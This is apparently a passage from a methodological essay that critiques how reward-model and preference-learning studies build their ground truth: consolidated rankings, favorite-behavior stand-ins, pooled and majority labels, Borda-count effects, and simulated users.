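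Suppose someone nearly always picks A over B and B over C, but once picks B from all three and once picks C over A. Apesteguia and Ballester's method would rank these options A, B, C. The cautious rule would put C above A because this person never chose A when C was available, so the two rare choices would outweigh all the others. Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method recovers the true ranking under many models of how people make mistakes. This is probably the best argument for consolidation, though it applies only to the order of the options, not the weights behind it.

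They report the lowest total alongside the ranking as a measure of how inconsistent the choices were. Evaluations of reward models should do the same. In the example, the order A, B, C contradicts 7 of the 30 answers, but someone who saw only the order would not know this.

Consistent answers can also be weaker evidence than they seem. *Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022) describes a test that Patrick Slater proposed in 1961. It finds the smallest number of answers that any ranking must contradict, then calculates how often coin flips would contradict a ranking as little. If every pair among five options is compared, coin flips would produce fully consistent answers 12% of the time (120 of 1,024 possible sets of answers). With six options the figure is 2%. The test can't be applied when the person ranks the five options directly, since a ranking can't contradict itself.

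*On Minimum Violations Ranking in Paired Comparisons* illustrates that the best ranking sometimes isn't unique. Suppose a person ranks the handovers A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Tuesday and C, A, B on Wednesday. Each of these orders disagrees with the other two on four pairs in total, and no order has fewer disagreements, yet each puts a different handover first. Madarasi notes that the best order is unique and easy to find if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on every pair. The person in the handover example prefers A to B only 62% of the time, so even a long series of their rankings would usually fail this condition.

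### A favorite behavior as the true weights

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) used a consolidated ranking to find each person's favorite robot behavior, then treated the numbers describing that behavior as the person's true feature weights.

The researchers' main aim was to find good features for Kuri, a robot that signals to people with images, sounds and movements. In a first study, 25 people designed four signals, such as one meaning that the robot had found an item. Participants could look through possible behaviors for as long as they liked. The researchers recorded which behaviors each person explored and which they ignored, then trained a neural network to turn every behavior into a list of features. The method, CLEA, gives two behaviors similar features if the same person explored both or ignored both, and different features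 if that person explored only one of them.

A second study tested these features on 42 other people:

1. Each participant ranked five behaviors at a time, ten times.
2. The fifth and tenth rankings were "super rankings", made up of earlier winners.
3. The researchers took the winner of the last super ranking as the participant's favorite.
4. They used the favorite's features as the participant's true weights, and measured the weight alignment between these and the weights learned from answers.

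The last step uses a measure from simulations, such as those in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) and *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), where the researchers generated the true weights themselves.

### Which results depend on the stand-in

The paper reports that CLEA's features outperformed those of self-supervised methods, which learn without human feedback, on four criteria. These criteria use different kinds of evidence.

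"Completeness" is accuracy on held-out choices, so it doesn't depend on the stand-in. "Simplicity" and "minimality" both do. They measure the area under the curve of weight alignment as the number of questions grows, which can range from −1 to 1. Simplicity covers feature lists of several lengths, while minimality covers only the shortest, which has eight features. For "explainability", participants picked their favorite among behaviors generated with the different methods. They chose CLEA's 16 times, significantly more often than chance, which is direct evidence that doesn't require true weights.

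The table compares held-out accuracy with the alignment area for eight features. CLEA+AE and CLEA+VAE are versions of CLEA that also train the network to reconstruct each behavior from its features.

| Signals | Features | Held-out accuracy | Alignment area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CLEA | 96% | −0.01 |
| Images | CLEA+AE | 97% | 0.44 |
| Images | CLEA+VAE | 81% | 0.26 |
| Sounds | CLEA | 89% | 0.08 |
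| Sounds | CLEA+AE | 95% | 0.34 |
| Sounds | CLEA+VAE | 80% | 0.52 |
| Movements | CLEA | 98% | 0.29 |
| Movements | CLEA+AE | 98% | 0.09 |
| Movements | CLEA+VAE | 94% | 0.00 |

Accuracy and alignment often disagree. For sounds, CLEA+VAE has the lowest accuracy and the highest alignment. For images, CLEA predicts 96% of choices, but its learned weights are unrelated to the favorite's features. This may be partly because accuracy was measured with a neural network reward model and alignment with a weighted sum of features. Still, a researcher with only the alignment figures would choose different features for sounds than one with only the accuracy figures.

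The held-out results support CLEA for images, where CLEA and CLEA+AE beat all the other methods, and for sounds, where CLEA+AE did. For movements, individual methods did not differ significantly, and a baseline named "Random" was among the most accurate.

The accuracy figures may also be too high. The researchers chose the network's settings using the first group's answers, which avoids one kind of leak, but their appendices don't describe how they split each participant's comparisons into training and test sets. If they split them by pair, even a learner with no information about the behaviors could score about 80%, as in the earlier example of a ranked set of five.

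Participants would have to repeat at least 95% of their answers for a model to reach 97% accuracy on independent questions, according to the formula for the accuracy ceiling. In the study of chatbot replies, people repeated only 68%. Kuri's signals may be much easier to tell apart than chatbot replies, but pairs taken from the same rankings would also explain the high accuracy. A network that learned each person's reward directly from the raw movements, without CLEA's features, reached only 57%, which is some evidence against a leak that any model could exploit. The same approach reached 94% for images and 90% for sounds.

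Super rankings make it harder to separate training data from test data. Suppose a researcher trains on the fifth ranking and tests on the first. Any behavior that appears in both must have won the first ranking, so a learner could infer the order of four of its ten pairs. If it guessed the other six, it would score 70% on average. The test should therefore use only behaviors that appear in none of the training rankings.

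### Is the winner really the favorite?

Suppose one behavior has a true reward two units above four equally good rivals. Under the Plackett–Luce model, it comes first in a ranking of all five with probability

e² / (e² + 4) = 65%.

A favorite that first appears in one of the first four rankings has to win that ranking, the fifth, and the tenth. With the same advantage each time, it wins all three only 27% of the time. If it first appears after the fifth ranking, it needs only two wins, and it wins both 42% of the time.

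These figures may be optimistic, because the rivals in a super ranking have all won before. If the favorite's lead shrinks to one unit in those rankings, its chance of winning all three falls to 11%. An error may then make little difference to the reward, since a rival that wins is likely to be nearly as good. But the alignment score compares features rather than rewards, and the rival's features can be completely different.

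In a knockout, a single defeat eliminates the favorite. If the person instead ranked the same five behaviors three times, a behavior two units ahead of the other four would come first at least twice 72% of the time. A knockout tests more behaviors for the same effort, so researchers could keep the early rounds and repeat only the last round. Against a rival one unit behind, the favorite wins one comparison 73% of the time and a best-of-five series 88% of the time.

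Hearing-aid researchers went further in *Relating hearing loss and executive functions to hearing aid users' preference*, where participants compared every pair of six settings at three levels of background noise and repeated the full set four or five times. The researchers switched the two buttons between rounds so that a habit of pressing the same one would not favor either setting. Each participant made 180 to 225 comparisons of half-minute recordings. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* points out that paired comparisons take too long for routine clinical use, and they would also take too long for most owners of a household robot.

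Even a perfectly consistent person can only choose the best of the behaviors they see. Eight ordinary rankings of five contain at most 40 different behaviors. If a robot has 1,000 behaviors and the researcher draws 40 at random, there is a 4% chance that the draw includes the best one. On average, the best of the 40 would rank about 24th overall.

This is harmless if many behaviors are almost equally good, but serious if the person wants something unusual. A simple check is to compare the favorite with new behaviors, including some that each learned reward model rates very highly. If the new ones often win, the favorite was a poor standard. The people who designed signals for Kuri in the first study could search freely until they were satisfied, so a signal designed this way would probably be a better stand-in than the winner of ten short rankings.

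### Why a favorite does not reveal the weights

Even if the researcher finds the true favorite without error, its features can point in a quite different direction from the person's weights. Among the handovers A, B and C, the favorite is A, with speed 4 and caution 0. The true weights on speed and caution are (1, 1), but the stand-in replaces them with (4, 0), which points in the same direction as (1, 0).

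| Learned weights (speed, caution) | Alignment with the favorite when it is A | Alignment with the favorite once D is available |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the truth | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 |
| (0.7, 1) | 0.57 | 0.93 |

With three handovers, a model that ignores caution gets a perfect score and a model with the true weights gets 0.71. When the robot learns the gentle handover D, with speed 1 and caution 4, the favorite changes to D. The score of the speed-only weights then drops to 0.24, and the weights (0.7, 1) score higher than the true weights, even though the person's preferences have not changed.

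The error comes from confusing what a person has chosen with how much they care about each property. An option's reward is the length of the weight vector times the length of the option's feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. An option with a long feature vector can therefore win even if another option's features align better with the weights. B's features, (2, 1.5), have an alignment of 0.99 with the true weights, but A wins because its vector is longer.

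If all the options have feature vectors of the same length, the favorite is the option closest in direction to the true weights, and it matches their direction exactly if any option does. The method is therefore justified, at least approximately, when the vectors have equal length and densely cover all directions. It also makes sense if the person has an ideal in mind and likes behaviors less the further they are from it. With vectors of equal length, ranking behaviors this way is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted sum whose weights are the features of the ideal.

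Covering all directions is difficult with many features. Suppose a person picks, without error, the best of 40 behaviors whose feature vectors have equal length and random directions. The favorite's alignment with the true weights is typically about 0.70 with eight features and about 0.19 with 128, the largest number in the CLEA experiments. A learner that found the true weights exactly would get these scores. Real feature vectors don't point in random directions, so the figures for an actual robot could be higher or lower.

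The score also depends on where each feature's scale begins, which is arbitrary. If the researcher adds 4 to the caution of every handover, all the rewards rise by 4 and the person's choices stay the same. But A's features become (4, 4), so the true weights now score 1 and the speed-only weights 0.71, which reverses the result.

This also makes comparisons between feature spaces unreliable. Each method in the CLEA study represents the same favorite with different numbers, so each gets its own "true" weights. An alignment of 0.44 in one space and one of 0.26 in another are therefore measured against different targets. In the handover example above, a learner could make identical predictions with both versions of the features but score 0.71 with one and 1 with the other.

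A better use of the favorite is to check where the learned reward ranks it among the behaviors the person saw. This rank means the same thing in every feature space and doesn't depend on the length of the vectors or the zero point. Among A, B and C, the true weights and the speed-only weights both rank A first, so the test correctly finds no difference between them. Among all four handovers, the true weights rank D first and the speed-only weights rank it third. This rank doesn't show how the model orders the other options, but held-out choices can test that.

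### Using the same answers twice

An alignment score is also too high if the answers that train the model also determine the favorite. Consider someone who has no preference among five behaviors and ranks them at random. Each behavior has one feature of its own, and a simple learner sets each weight to that behavior's wins minus its losses. The weights, from first place to last, are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The alignment with the winner's features is

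4 / √(16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) = 0.63.

The learner appears to have recovered a good part of the person's preferences, even though there was nothing to learn. If a second random ranking determines the favorite, the average alignment is 0.

It is unclear how far this affects the CLEA results. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić measured alignment after 100 pairwise questions, which they call simulated in one experiment and observed in another. Ten rankings of five contain 100 pairs, so the answers may have come from the same rankings that produced the favorite. If a program instead generated the answers from the favorite's features, the score measures how fast a learner finds weights the researchers had already fixed and provides little evidence about the participant. The areas near or below zero make this second possibility less likely, because answers generated from the favorite should pull the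 learned weights toward it.

The fix is to find the favorite with one set of rankings and train on a second set that contains different behaviors. The two sets can then swap roles, so none of the participant's answers are wasted. The final super ranking must not combine winners from both sets.

### A ranking that an algorithm builds

Researchers can also start from a person's comparisons and let an algorithm construct the reference ranking. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, do this for policies, starting from pairs of trajectories in which one was preferred and the other rejected. Their method, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), has four steps:

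1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This becomes the bottom of the ranking.
2. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate how good each action would be if an expert took over afterward.
3. Repeatedly shift the policy toward actions with higher estimates, and save several versions along the way. Later versions rank higher.
4. Calculate the value of each saved policy under the reward model being tested, and correlate the resulting order with the reference ranking.

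The ranking is meant to detect smaller differences than a test that only checks whether preferred trajectories score higher than rejected ones. Wang and colleagues tested it on a task where a simulated agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach a goal. The true reward and a copy with potential shaping both scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for a false second goal lowered the score to 0.64, a large bonus lowered it to 0.48, and a constant reward scored −0.94. The first four rewards all scored a perfect 1 on TAC, the alignment coefficient based on pairs. Results on a simulated running task were similar.

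These results depend on the strong assumption that all the preferred trajectories come from a single expert policy that is optimal under the unknown true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from one other policy. The experiments were designed to satisfy this approximately, with preferred trajectories taken from an agent trained on the true reward and rejected ones from an earlier stage of the same training.

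A person's choices rarely separate expert behavior from inferior behavior. Someone choosing between two clumsy handovers may pick the less clumsy one, but that doesn't make it expert. In a series of rankings like Kuri's, the same behavior can win one round and lose the next, so it would count as both expert and inferior.

The extra detail in the reference ranking can also add little information. Suppose a person prefers B to C, and the algorithm builds policies that perform B 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, and C otherwise. Any reward model that scores B above C will rank all five policies correctly, so the speed-only weights and the true weights both get a perfect score. For a one-off choice between two options, the five-policy ranking adds no information to the person's single answer. Rankings can reveal more in tasks with many steps, because the intermediate policies lead to new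 situations, but the order of those policies still comes from the algorithm and not from the person.

An exact update does not always improve the policy from every situation, although Wang and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a robot can choose a simple handover worth 5 or an elaborate one worth 10 if it goes well and −10 if the robot drops the cup. The expert chooses the elaborate handover and never drops the cup. The starting policy chooses it half the time and drops the cup in 99% of those attempts, for an average reward of −2.4.

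The algorithm rates the elaborate handover at 10 because it assumes the expert will finish it. With the update strength α set to 10, one update raises the share of elaborate handovers to 62% but the success rate only to 7%. The average reward falls to −3.5, yet the reference ranking puts the new policy above the old one. Further updates would eventually reach the expert's policy, so the top of the ranking is safer than the bottom.

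In the door task, the true reward's score of 0.98 indicates that the saved policies' true values closely followed the reference order. Nobody can run that check for a person, because their true reward is never observed. Wang and colleagues recognize that poor estimates from limited data can make the order wrong, and that a high score guarantees quality only within the range of the trajectories provided. A partial remedy is to show the person behavior from neighboring policies in the reference ranking and ask which they prefer. If they often prefer the lower-ranked one, the algorithm's order does not match their preferences.

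## Rankings and labels pooled across people

One person can rarely give enough answers to build a dependable standard, so researchers often pool answers from several people. The pooled ranking or majority label is usually more stable than any one person could provide. But averaging over people removes the preferences they don't share as well as their inconsistencies, whereas averaging one person's repeated answers removes only the inconsistencies.

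### What the average leaves out

Suppose 60% of a robot's users care mostly about speed, with weights of (1.5, 0.5) on speed and caution, and the other 40% care mostly about caution, with weights of (0.5, 1.5). Their rewards for the three handovers are:

| Handover | Speed group (60%) | Caution group (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| B | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

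A ranks first on average, but the caution group ranks it last. Surveying more users would make the average more precise without bringing it closer to what the caution group wants.

Majority labels don't show how disagreement is spread across people. Suppose that on every question 60% of people prefer option A and 40% prefer option B. A model that always answers A scores 100% against the majority labels, but it agrees with the average person only 60% of the time. The labels are the same whether the same people are in the minority every time or everyone is in the minority equally often. In the first case, the model is wrong on every question for 40% of people, while in the second it is right 60% of the time for each person.

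The model's score also depends on the size of the panel. If five randomly chosen people answer each question, the majority picks A only 68% of the time, so the model scores 68%. With 101 people per question, it scores 98%, although it agrees with individuals no more often than before.

On real panels, a consensus can look more representative than it is because each person's own label helps determine it. In the data used by *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), three people labeled each item, and the majority label matched individuals' own labels 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. Any majority of three people includes at least two of them, so the match can't fall below 67%. The reported figures imply that two randomly chosen panel members gave the same label only about 60% of the time for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness. A fairer test would compare each person's label with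 the consensus of the other panel members.

### Whose answers go into the pool

A pooled label also depends on who is in the pool. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of chatbot replies. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these.

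This is weaker evidence of a difference between experts and crowdworkers than it seems, because two people can easily agree by chance. If the groups did not differ and everyone picked the more popular reply 80% of the time, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners in 11% of the comparisons where the two members of each pair agreed. The result does show that agreement between two people is an unreliable ground truth for a single comparison.

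Despite these conflicts, both pools ranked the six chatbots in the dataset identically, because most of the differences canceled out over thousands of comparisons. Jha calculates a 28% chance that at least one chatbot would have changed places, or 86% with ten chatbots. A stable leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about the individual labels that a reward model learns from.

### Separating slips from stable opinions

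When each person labels an item only once, researchers cannot tell a careless answer from a real difference of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines hate-speech labels from three people per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may only mean that one person misread the post.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeated questions to separate the two. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labeled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. The calculation behind the accuracy ceiling then converts r, the rate at which people contradict themselves, into p, the chance that an answer differs from the primary label:

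p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Their main example was a collection of 1.8 million online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, including about 100,000 repeated labels. People presumably waver more on contested comments, so the researchers estimated p separately for different levels of disagreement. For comments with a 6–4 split, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. If 60% of the labels say "toxic", the share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic" is

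(0.6 − p) / (1 − 2p) = 65%.

Removing the slips makes the majority larger, but 35% of people still disagree with it.

Gordon and colleagues then scored models against labels drawn from these corrected shares. The table shows results for a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority label correctly. For toxicity, the measure is ROC AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The other figures are accuracies.

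| Task | Against majority labels | Against stable opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | 100% | 63% |
| Adult content on web pages | 100% | 80% |
| Objects in photographs | 100% | 91% |
| Meanings of words in sentences | 100% | 99.7% |

A real toxicity model's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726, close to the 0.734 scored by a model that predicts the majority label perfectly. Predicting the majority better could therefore hardly raise the real model's score, because nearly all of the remaining shortfall comes from disagreement between people.

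The correction is only approximate. The researchers checked it on 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times, which gives a more direct estimate of that person's primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured with single labels and accuracy measured with these estimates. The datasets on credibility, photographs and word meanings had no repeated labels, so the researchers estimated p from patterns across people instead. On the toxicity data, that method gives the perfect majority model a score of 0.81 instead of 0.73.

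The method also estimates how many people hold each opinion but not who they are, so it can't distinguish a model that is sometimes wrong for everyone from one that is always wrong for the same people. To tell these apart, researchers have to keep each person's answers separate and report the model's accuracy for each person.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes no single ranking can represent a group, even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose the three conflicting rankings that one person gave on different days now come from three people:

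- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cleo: C, A, B

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so any ranking of the three handovers contradicts at least one of them.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their answers gives the three handovers equal scores, because each wins exactly half of its comparisons. It predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if everyone were indifferent, although each person has a clear favorite. Three separate reward models could predict every answer.

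Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can match all of a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also prove that with three or more people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. This second result assumes that people's rankings come from a certain class of random models, including the one where all rankings are equally likely. Under that model, three people ranking three options produce a cycle only 6% of the time.

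Real preferences have more structure than random rankings. If almost everyone dislikes spilled coffee, no cycle will put a spill above a clean handover. A single cycle among a thousand mediocre options would also satisfy the theorem without affecting what a robot does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a more informative measure, which estimates how common cycles are and gives less weight to those that include a nearly even split.

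### What a reward model learns from mixed answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a standard reward model fitted to mixed answers ranks options by their Borda counts. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options. The model therefore may not learn the majority's preferences or the average of people's rewards, even without a cycle. Borda counts can also combine one person's rankings, but here the votes come from people who want different things.

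The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't improve the predictions. This is true only if each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores must follow the order of the actual win rates, which are the Borda counts. (A penalty on large scores doesn't change the order.)

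Suppose the robot's two groups of users answer without error. The speed group ranks the handovers A, B, C, and the caution group ranks them B, C, A.

| Handover | Share preferring it to the others | Borda count | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 4.4 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% | 3.55 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% | 1.8 |

The reward model ranks B first, even though A has the highest average reward and a majority prefers it to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head-to-head. B is arguably a good compromise because it is nobody's last choice, but its top score doesn't mean that it is most users' favorite or gives them the most reward.

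The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the researcher never shows C, A beats B 60% to 40% and the reward model puts A first. The speed group could also get A ranked first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Error-free comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so pooling them can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The low-income minority may need this information to afford college. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns to score answers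 higher when they omit it, although including it would do more good on average.

The researchers prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the order of average rewards in every case. Pooling does recover that order if, roughly, people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every option. This condition fails for the Pell Grant because a minority cares about it far more than everyone else does.

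### Reliable for the group, wrong for the person

Researchers often defend a pooled ranking by showing that it is reliable, usually with one of two measures. Split-half reliability divides the panel into two random halves, builds a ranking from each and correlates the two rankings. Kendall's W measures how far all the members agree. If m people rank n options, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks they give option i, then

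W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − average R)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the rank sums are equal, as they are for Ana, Ben and Cleo. For three speed users and two caution users, the rank sums are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, so W is 0.28. W would average 0.20 for five random rankings.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to compare ratings with pairwise preferences. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition, and two days later they compared pairs of the same paintings.

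| Measure | Preferences | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Average correlation between two experts | 0.739 | 0.621 |

Preferences probably did better than ratings partly because more work went into them. For each quality, an expert compared each painting with about 24 others but rated it only once. The comparisons took 108 of the 115 hours of work. To compare single judgments, the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise choices. Preferences still showed more agreement, but this comparison is also imperfect because ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties.

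A split-half reliability of 0.836 means that another panel of similar experts would probably produce a similar ranking, but that ranking may not fit each expert. Individual experts' correlations with the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, even though the consensus included their own judgments. All five experts gave the same answer for only 42% of pairs.

Inconsistency alone probably can't explain this. The experts judged some pairs twice, and the least consistent expert gave the same answer 78% of the time. If all five had shared preferences and been that inconsistent, they would have been unanimous on about 52% of pairs. The experts may have looked too consistent because they remembered their first answers, but the gap suggests that their preferences differed.

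The reliability of a panel's average ranking is less informative about individuals as the panel grows. Suppose any two people's rankings correlate at 0.2. The average rankings from two panels of 50 people would correlate at about 0.93, but a typical person's ranking would correlate with either average at only about 0.43. As the panels grow, the reliability approaches 1, while the typical person's correlation with the consensus stays below 0.45.

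### When an automatic judge replaces the panel

Panels are expensive, so researchers sometimes use one to choose an automatic judge, which then replaces the panel. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* for a system that turns data into charts with written insights. There is no correct answer to how insightful a chart is, so they used a language model to judge the results and wrote three sets of instructions for it, called easy, moderate and harsh.

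Four people with experience in data visualization compared reports in pairs, five reports at a time. On the main dataset, the harsh judge agreed most closely with their rankings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.55, versus 0.45 for the moderate judge and 0.40 for the easy one. The researchers used the harsh judge as their "pseudo ground-truth" for the rest of the study.

The evidence for this choice is thin. The differences between the judges are small compared with the variation between the four people, whose agreement with the harsh judge had a standard deviation of 0.30. Individual agreement scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 would give this average and standard deviation, and the judge would then hardly represent the first person. The people also disagreed with one another. Kendall's W for the reports used to test the harsh judge was 0.59, which corresponds to an average correlation of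 about 0.45 between two people's rankings.

The researchers then tested a method of discarding weak drafts early, and the average score rose from 61.64 to 65.86. These scores came from the harsh judge, which now ran on GPT-4.1-nano instead of GPT-4o, the model used in the comparison with people. The gain shows that the new reports suit this version of the judge better. The four people compared high-scoring reports from different versions of the system and found them about equally good. Gan and colleagues attribute this to all the reports being strong, which may be true but doesn't confirm the gain.

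### When to pool

Pooling is appropriate when people are trying to judge the same thing and differ mainly because they make mistakes. Examples include naming the object in a photograph and deciding whether a robot spilled the coffee. An expert panel can also define a professional standard, such as good brush technique, even if some members' personal taste in paintings differs from that standard.

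The wording of a question can determine whether people judge by a standard or by their own taste. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) pooled answers from 264 people about images that a program had redrawn in the style of a painting. They asked which image better preserved the content, which better captured the style, and which was closer to an ideal combination, and deliberately did not ask which was more appealing. When other people repeated some of the comparisons between versions of the same picture, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.66 for content and 0.55 for the ideal combination. People seem to share a standard for preserving content more than for combining it ideally with style.

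When the question is about taste or values, a pooled answer can still be a useful starting point for someone who has given few answers. Suppose a person's ratings of an item vary around their own long-run average with a variance of 1, and these averages vary from person to person with a variance of 0.25. If we estimate this person's average from the group's average, the expected squared error is 0.25. If we use the mean of n of their own ratings, it is 1/n, so their own ratings are more accurate once there are more than four. Combining the two works better than using either alone, but the test should still use the person's own answers, because a pooled standard would penalize the model for learning how this person differs from others.

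Some decisions, such as whether a website removes a comment, have to be the same for everyone. Pooling is unavoidable in these cases, but it produces a collective decision, and someone has to choose whose opinions count and how to combine them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes making this choice explicit, as in selecting a jury, instead of leaving it to a majority vote that overrides minority groups. A household robot handing someone a cup rarely has this problem. It can learn what counts as a spill from everyone, and how fast to move from the person it is serving.

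## Simulated users and preferences assigned by the experimenter

Favorite behaviors, consolidated rankings and majority labels all come from real answers, so nobody can say how far they are from the true reward. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the true reward in advance, then either writing a program that answers according to it or telling real people what to prefer. They can then compute alignment and regret, but only for a preference they chose themselves. More recently, researchers have had a language model play a particular person, giving up the known reward in the hope of getting more realistic answers.

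### The inverse crime

Scientists who reconstruct hidden things from indirect measurements, such as an object's shape from the waves it scatters, also test their methods on artificial data. The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" for producing that data with the same model the method uses to interpret it. *The inverse crime* quotes their warning that the program that produces the data should have "no connection" to the one that interprets it.

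Testing a Bradley–Terry learner on answers drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula is an inverse crime, meaning that the same model both generates the data and is used to fit it. The learner's assumptions are true by construction, so with enough varied answers it will find the true weights. The test can reveal a bug in the program, or questions that were too few or badly chosen, but it can't show whether people choose according to the formula.

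Suppose the true weights on speed and caution are both 1, and the learner gets unlimited answers about the handovers A, B and C. One simulated user follows the Bradley–Terry model. Another always recognizes the better handover but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, however easy the choice is.

| Simulated user | Learned weights | Alignment | Regret once D is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the Bradley–Terry model | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
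| Slips 10% of the time | (0.82, 0) | 0.71 | 1 |

The user who slips picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, so the learner infers that the two reward gaps are equal. Going from A to B trades 2 points of speed for 1.5 of caution, while going from B to C trades 2 for only 0.5. The gaps can be equal only if caution is worth nothing. More answers would not help. A researcher who had simulated only the first user would have reported perfect recovery.

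A test of this kind is still useful. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, treats it as a natural first check that the program works, to be followed by a test with an independent model, or at least one computed on a different and much finer grid. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that the noise and the physical assumptions should change too. *AdjointFlow* (2026) follows part of this advice by training a method on simulated waves and testing it on waves from less accurate simulations. Performance changed little except on one set of test images. For preferences, the equivalent would be to test on simulated users who make other kinds of mistakes, whose reward is not a weighted sum, or who care about something the learner doesn't measure.

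*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that it arguably commits the inverse crime, but argues that its aim is to compare methods under equal conditions. A different model of the data might lower every score but should not change the ranking. The ranking held when the researchers varied the blur in their test images. This defense is reasonable if all the methods depend equally on the assumed data model. Preference learners often don't, because some of them ask questions that are easy for a simulated user to answer and hard for a person.

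### From simulated users to fourteen people

The handover study by Dennler and colleagues compares three ways of choosing which movements a person ranks. Infogain picks the movements whose ranking would reveal the most about the weights. CMA-ES generates movements similar to those the person ranked highly, which improves them from round to round but makes them hard to tell apart. The researchers' own method, CMA-ES-IG, generates candidates as CMA-ES does, then sorts them into clusters and shows the center of each so the movements look different.

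One hundred simulated users with random true weights each gave 30 rankings of four options. The program drew the rankings from the Plackett–Luce formula, which the learner also used to interpret them. An earlier paper on the method, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, introduces this simulation as a way to validate the algorithm before showing it to users, which fairly describes what the simulation can do. The table gives the weight alignment, averaged over the session.

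| Number of features | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Infogain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Regret followed the same pattern. CMA-ES-IG scored highest at every size on a third measure, "quality", the average true reward of the movements the user sees while teaching.

The researchers then simulated four robot tasks with four features each, and Infogain had the highest alignment in all four. They report that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 lower, but their table shows a larger gap for choosing a robot's voice, where CMA-ES-IG scored 0.80 and Infogain 0.85.

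Dennler and colleagues had to drop alignment, regret and quality for their 14 real participants and use questionnaires instead. Participants rated, from 0 to 8, how much the robot seemed to adapt. The average ratings were 5.2 for CMA-ES-IG, 4.7 for CMA-ES and 4.5 for Infogain. Participants also ranked the three methods, and Infogain came last on average.

The real robots used four and six features, a range in which Infogain had learned the simulated users' weights at least as accurately as the other methods. This doesn't conflict with the participants' judgments, which were about what it was like to teach the robot. Infogain keeps showing mediocre movements even as its estimate improves, because those are the informative ones. The paper concludes that its simulated results "robustly transfer" to real use, but the study supports this only for the visible improvement during teaching, since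 it did not test how accurately any method had learned the participants' preferences.

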